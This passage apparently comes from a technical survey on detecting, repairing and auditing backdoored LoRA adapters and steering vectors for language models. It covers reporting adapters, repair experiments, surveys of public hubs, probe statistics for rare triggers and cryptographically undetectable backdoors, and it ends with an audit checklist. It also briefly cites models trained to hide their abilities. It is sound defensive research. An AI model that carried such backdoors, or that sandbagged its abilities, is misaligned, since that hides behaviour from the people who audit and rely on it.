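With the reporting adapter loaded, two models trained to hide some of their abilities described this kind of behavior in 33.0% of responses, but models without the behavior also described it in 15.8% of theirs. The difference is useful when comparing many responses, but a single report is weak evidence. Because of the false reports, someone looking for several hidden behaviors would need to confirm each reported one separately.

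### Comparing the adapted model with its base

A standard reporting adapter receives the same input x as the adapter it is meant to describe. If Δh is what the suspect adapter adds to a layer's output, the output with both adapters is

Wx + Δh + B′A′x

where B′ and A′ belong to the reporting adapter. Later layers receive only the sum, so they can't directly tell which part came from fine-tuning. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, give the reporting adapter separate access to the base model's output and the change:

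Wx + B′[A₁ norm(Wx); A₂ norm(Δh)]

The semicolon means B′ receives both results side by side. The normalization puts Wx and Δh on comparable scales, so a small change isn't lost next to the much larger base output. It also removes most of the information about the overall size of the change, which might have helped in judging its strength.

Yoshida and colleagues studied unintended safety changes in 213 public fine-tuned models rather than models with planted behaviors. They compared each model with its base on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence and computer crime. They then trained the reporting adapter to describe whether the model had become safer or riskier in each category. It also worked on models and categories it had not been trained on, and it generally did better than a standard reporting adapter.

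Because the defender asks about each category separately, the reporting adapter can describe several changes in one model, including a small change in one category when there is a large change in another. But the categories limit what the defender asks about. The benchmark requests did not include secret triggers, so a model with an inactive backdoor could count as unchanged in the training data.

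Zhong and Raghunathan compared three public chat models with their base models without choosing categories of change in advance. They ran a million conversations through the chat models and collected those with the most extreme activations along each direction of the weight difference. Another language model then looked for what the conversations had in common, which produced a list of possible changes.

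On Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the directions had descriptions that mentioned emoji, compared with one or two on the other models. This was consistent with a separate test, in which Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts and the other models did so in 26% and 6%. The method also found directions related to math, refusals and prompts for image generators.

The list was incomplete, though. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the sampled fine-tuning data for another model, OLMo, but none of OLMo's directions had a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the training may not have changed the model's behavior on political subjects. Some directions also respond to several unrelated subjects, and a short description may omit some of those subjects. The main limitation for backdoors is that a trigger can't produce an extreme activation if it never appears in the conversations.

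### Repair by further training

The simplest response to a suspect adapter is to stop using it, so repair is worthwhile only if the adapter is hard to replace. Obidov and colleagues used the same 75 adapters to compare seven methods that change the model or how it generates text. Six of the methods, including removing less important weights and storing weights less precisely, left the payload active on an average of 91% of triggered prompts, compared with 97% before repair. One of the six was designed to repair a poisoned base model, so its failure on poisoned adapters is less surprising.

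Fine-tuning on clean examples worked much better, lowering the average to 9.1%. But it had a serious side effect, which is visible in the results for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Each pair gives the share of requests the model answered when the trigger was present, then the share when it was absent.

| Base model | Before repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 85.9% / 24.7% | 10.1% / 8.5% |
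| Llama-3 | 86.5% / 2.6% | 51.9% / 51.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 86.5% / 4.0% | 40.4% / 38.4% |
| Vicuna | 87.9% / 12.1% | 2.2% / 2.0% |
| Llama-2 | 86.9% / 3.0% | 41.4% / 37.6% |

After fine-tuning, the trigger made little difference in any of the models, so the repair succeeded if measured only by how much the trigger changes behavior. But three of the models had become much more likely to answer harmful requests without the trigger, which meant that anyone could exploit them, not only people who knew it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself, so this new weakness may not have come from the backdoor.

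Obidov and colleagues don't report these repair rates separately for adapters with one trigger and adapters with several. The two three-phrase designs in *LoRA-Patch* have only one payload each, so neither can show whether removing one payload leaves a different one behind. In the experiment with eight backdoors in a fully trained model, removing one sometimes removed others, but some survived. A defender who finds several triggers should therefore retest all of them after a repair, including those the repair did not target.

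### Repair by lowering the rank

Another possible repair is to shrink a finished adapter by keeping only its strongest rank-1 pieces. In the earlier example, an ordinary task had 12 pieces of strength 1, and each of four backdoors with separate payloads added a piece of strength 4. Reducing this adapter from rank 16 to rank 8 would keep all four backdoors and remove eight of the 12 ordinary pieces, which would hurt performance on the ordinary task.

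Removing the strongest pieces instead would work better in this example, but the number to remove depends on whether the triggers share a payload. If four triggers share one, they contribute a single piece of strength 8, and removing it disables all of them. If each has its own payload, removing one piece leaves three backdoors, and a defender who stopped once the first known trigger no longer worked would miss the other three.

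Lelle found that measures of concentration barely separated clean adapters from poisoned ones, so a backdoor in a real adapter isn't reliably the strongest component. A defender who keeps only the strong components might remove a weak backdoor, but a strong backdoor might share its direction with the advertised task.

No one appears to have tested whether shrinking a finished adapter can remove several backdoors. Lelle's comparison of ranks doesn't test this because it used new adapters trained at rank 8. A rank-16 adapter cut down to rank 8 could keep a backdoor it had already learned well.

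## Published adapters and vectors: what surveys show and what an audit can establish

Researchers made nearly all the poisoned adapters in these experiments themselves. The adapters people download come from public hubs, which scan files for malicious code but generally don't test for trained backdoors. Research on adapters does not seem to include a confirmed case of a trained backdoor in circulation. An audit of a single file can rule out some hidden behaviors, but not one that only a rare trigger activates.

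### How many adapters people share

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main hub for language models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had more of them than any other base model. Only 958 of the Llama adapters remained after the researchers removed those with no license information, unusual settings or faulty weights.

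The analyst firm theCUBE Research counted 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026. About 86% had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. These figures cover every kind of model, but if adapters follow the same pattern, a hub could protect most users by closely checking the small share that are downloaded most. That would not stop an attacker targeting one particular company, because a single download would be enough.

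*Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study in which Civitai, a site for sharing image models, trained 868,069 LoRAs a month, though their makers may not have published them all. The most popular adapters for image generators have hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. Users choose adapters mainly by preview images, descriptions and ratings.

An adapter may also run on base models that nobody tested it with. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found 874 different adapters in the records of commercial image-generation services, where 22.3% of requests used at least one adapter. About 90% of the adapters appeared with only one or two base models, but five appeared with 18 or more.

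### What a sample of public adapters contained

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for two language models and randomly sampled 40 results for each. They checked whether each adapter's settings file named exactly the right base model and whether the Frobenius norm of its whole update was above 1.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
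|---|---|---|
| Files loaded | 35 | 27 |
| Named a different base model | 15 | 26 |
| Had a near-zero update | 10 | 1 |
| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 |

Only six of the 80 adapters passed, but the other 74 were not necessarily defective. Almost all the Mistral adapters were for an earlier version of the model and may work well on it. The result better measures how often someone picking an adapter from search results would get the wrong one.

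Using an adapter with the wrong version of its base model can sharply reduce accuracy. The hub page for one adapter listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four sound adapters, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Adapters can also have unadvertised effects on the correct base model. A public math adapter, trained on a different set of problems, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 66.0%.

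The survey did not look for triggers, so it gives no estimate of how common backdoors are.

### Malicious code and trained backdoors

Some model files can run code on the user's computer. The main risk is pickle, a Python format that can execute instructions as it loads. Hugging Face's hub lists the modules that each pickle file imports so that users can spot suspicious ones (*Pickle Scanning*). It also scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository (*Malware Scanning*). Hugging Face uses further scanners from the security company JFrog (*Third-party scanner*) and from Protect AI. In October 2025, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) announced that it would contribute its analysis.

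Security companies often call this kind of code a backdoor. JFrog, for example, warns that attackers are already trying to insert backdoors into pretrained models, and it flagged about 100 models in one scan of the hub. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of them opened a connection that could let an attacker control the user's computer, though security researchers may have uploaded some of the files as tests.

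These cases of malicious code are separate from trained backdoors. Malicious code works through the file format, and the model's weights can be harmless. A trained backdoor is in the weights, so an adapter that switches to French after a secret phrase can contain only numbers. If its publisher stores it as safetensors, a format that holds numbers and labels but no code, the file contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

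The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that public adapters are clean. Lyu and colleagues write that the main sharing sites generally don't check LoRAs for backdoors, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that adapters circulate without institutional review. A backdoor could therefore go unnoticed until someone used its trigger. Even then, the user might not connect one strange answer with the adapter.

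### An audit of eight steering libraries

Hugging Face also hosts many ready-made steering vectors, though nobody seems to have counted them. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source libraries for making or applying such vectors. None checks a digital signature or hash, so users get no warning if someone has replaced a vector after publication. All eight allow changes to the residual stream at any layer and at any strength. None monitors the running model for unusual changes, and seven can also access the user's files.

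Some of this access is unavoidable because a steering library's purpose is to change the residual stream. Checking hashes and limiting a vector's strength would be easier to add. Yan and colleagues report that four of the libraries use pickle and can run code when they load a file. But their table lists EasySteer, one of the four, as using two other formats, so the count may be wrong.

The audit covered the software but not the published vectors, so it does not show whether any of them are poisoned. A signature would not show this either, because it can confirm who published a vector but not what the vector does.

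### What a series of clean probes shows

Suppose an auditor tests an adapter on n inputs, chosen at random from some large set, and sees no hidden behavior. If the behavior appears on a fraction f of that set, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the behavior does not appear in 300 probes, the auditor can be fairly confident that it occurs on no more than about 1% of inputs like those tested. With 3,000 probes, that limit falls to about 0.1%.

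The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Three thousand ordinary questions provide almost no evidence about a trigger that never appears in such questions. If the trigger is one of the trillion three-word phrases that 10,000 common words can form, 3,000 random guesses have about a one in 330 million chance of finding it.

The odds improve greatly if the backdoor responds to more than the exact phrase.

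| What activates the backdoor | Share of three-word phrases | Random probes for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase containing one particular word | 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Any phrase beginning with one particular word | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Any phrase beginning with two particular words | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| One exact phrase | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

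At a thousand probes a second, the first search takes ten seconds and the last takes 95 years. Some of Lelle's adapters belong near the first two rows because they responded to almost any citation containing "RFC" or any phrase beginning with "per". The figures assume that the trigger always works and that the auditor recognizes the payload. If the trigger works only half the time, the search takes twice as many probes.

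Having several triggers makes the first one easier to find, but finding them all takes longer. Suppose an adapter has eight backdoors, each triggered by a different single word. About 1,250 random phrases give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but finding all eight with the same confidence takes about 17,000. An auditor who stops at the first discovery will probably miss most of the others.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

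Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computation. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes the construction, which relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker attaches a signature checker to an ordinary classifier, and the checker changes the classifier's answer only if the input contains a validly signed message.

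The proof for this construction covers black-box tests, in which the auditor can run the model but not look inside it. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge one to notice any difference. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one without the key.

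Goldwasser and colleagues also define a stronger, white-box form of undetectability, in which the auditor has both the weights and the training data. They prove it only for certain simple networks with randomly chosen features, and the proofs require further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

Neither result covers a low-rank adapter for a language model. The black-box construction adds a new component, whereas an adapter can only change matrices that the model already has. The adapter would therefore have to make the frozen layers carry out the signature check. This is harder than storing the public key, which can be as short as 256 bits, while a rank-16 adapter can hold millions of bits. Zeng and Lee's theorem implies that an adapter can make the layers do the check at a rank of half the model's width, if some transformer of the same size can do the calculation. There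 seems to be no such proof for rank 16.

Someone who downloads an adapter also has its weights, so a guarantee that holds only against black-box testing would not be enough to hide a backdoor. Attackers may not need cryptography, since an exact three-word trigger phrase is impractical to find by random probing.

### Checking a third-party adapter

An auditor can start with the checks that need only the files and then move on to those that run the model.

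1. Check the file format and hash. Accepting only safetensors, or another format that can't contain code, rules out code that runs on loading. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. If it matches the one recorded earlier, nobody has replaced the file since, though the original may have been poisoned. The auditor should also compare any tokenizer files with the base model's, because they control how the model splits up text. One of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues rejected came with files that did not match.

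2. Read the rank, the modified layers and the declared base model, and compute the size of the update. This rules out changes to any matrix that the file does not include, as well as an adapter that does almost nothing. It also catches the wrong base model if the settings file is accurate. The rank does not limit the number of triggers.

3. Run a weight scanner calibrated on adapters with the same base model, rank and training method. A pass makes backdoors like the ones used for calibration less likely. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds. The scanner that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues developed was perfect on its own test adapters, but an earlier version did no better than chance on another collection.

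4. Run probes, including ordinary tasks, harmful requests and phrases that might be triggers. If n random probes are clean, this rules out, with 95% confidence, any recognizable behavior that appears on more than about 3/n of such inputs. Hand-picked phrases can find a backdoor much faster, but the formula does not apply to them.

5. Compare the adapted model with its base on the same inputs. This can rule out large changes of disposition on the subjects tested, including changes that probes alone would miss because the base model sometimes shows the same behavior. For instance, if a model already mentions a brand in 60% of its answers, about 50 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 84%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 answers from each.

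The comparison has to include realistic tasks. When Aharon and colleagues compared outputs on ten short prompts, the adapter for the wrong version of Llama looked no more unusual than the sound ones. The damage appeared only on full math problems.

Phan and Nguyen Ngoc (2026) combine checks of an adapter's source, weights, behavior and use after deployment into one risk score. In their tests, the behavior and weight checks were the most useful. A single score helps decide which adapters to examine first, but good results on several checks can hide a serious failure on another. Requiring an adapter to pass every check before it is used is safer.

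The same sequence works for a steering vector, with a few changes. The file should contain only one number for each dimension of the residual stream at each layer it modifies. This rules out a trained gate like the one in Yan and colleagues' plugin. Users have to check the hash themselves, since none of the eight libraries checks it. The tests should include harmful requests even if the vector is only meant to change formatting, because such vectors can also weaken refusals.

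### Checking a merging pipeline

Each adapter should go through these checks before merging because, as Obidov and colleagues point out, merging an adapter into the base model can dilute the signal of a backdoor. Screening can also matter more than the choice of merging method. When Aharon and colleagues replaced two of their four sound adapters with two that had failed their checks, GSM8K accuracy after merging fell from 61.5% to 49.1%. A merging method designed to reduce interference recovered only about three points of the loss.

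After merging, the auditor can check the arithmetic by subtracting the base weights and every recorded update, multiplied by its coefficient:

W_merged − W − λ₁ΔW₁ − λ₂ΔW₂ − … − λ_kΔW_k

The result should be zero apart from rounding error. A zero result rules out an undeclared component or a wrong coefficient, but it does not test what the combination does. Other merging methods need their own formulas. If a method drops weights at random, the auditor also needs the random seed to repeat the calculation.

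The last step is to repeat the probes on the merged model and compare it with the base again, which can rule out common failures caused by the merge itself. When Aharon and colleagues merged their four sound adapters at full strength, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, it fell only to 56.1%. Testing after adding each adapter also shows which additions lower the score. In a full-strength merge, GSM8K accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5% as they added the adapters one at a time.

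A negative coefficient reverses everything an adapter does. In an earlier run of the full-strength merge, subtracting half of the math adapter instead of adding it raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.3% to 67.2%. But subtracting an adapter that makes a model refuse more harmful requests could make it refuse fewer. Tests of the adapter at its normal strength would not reveal this, so the auditor has to test the merged model with the negative coefficient.
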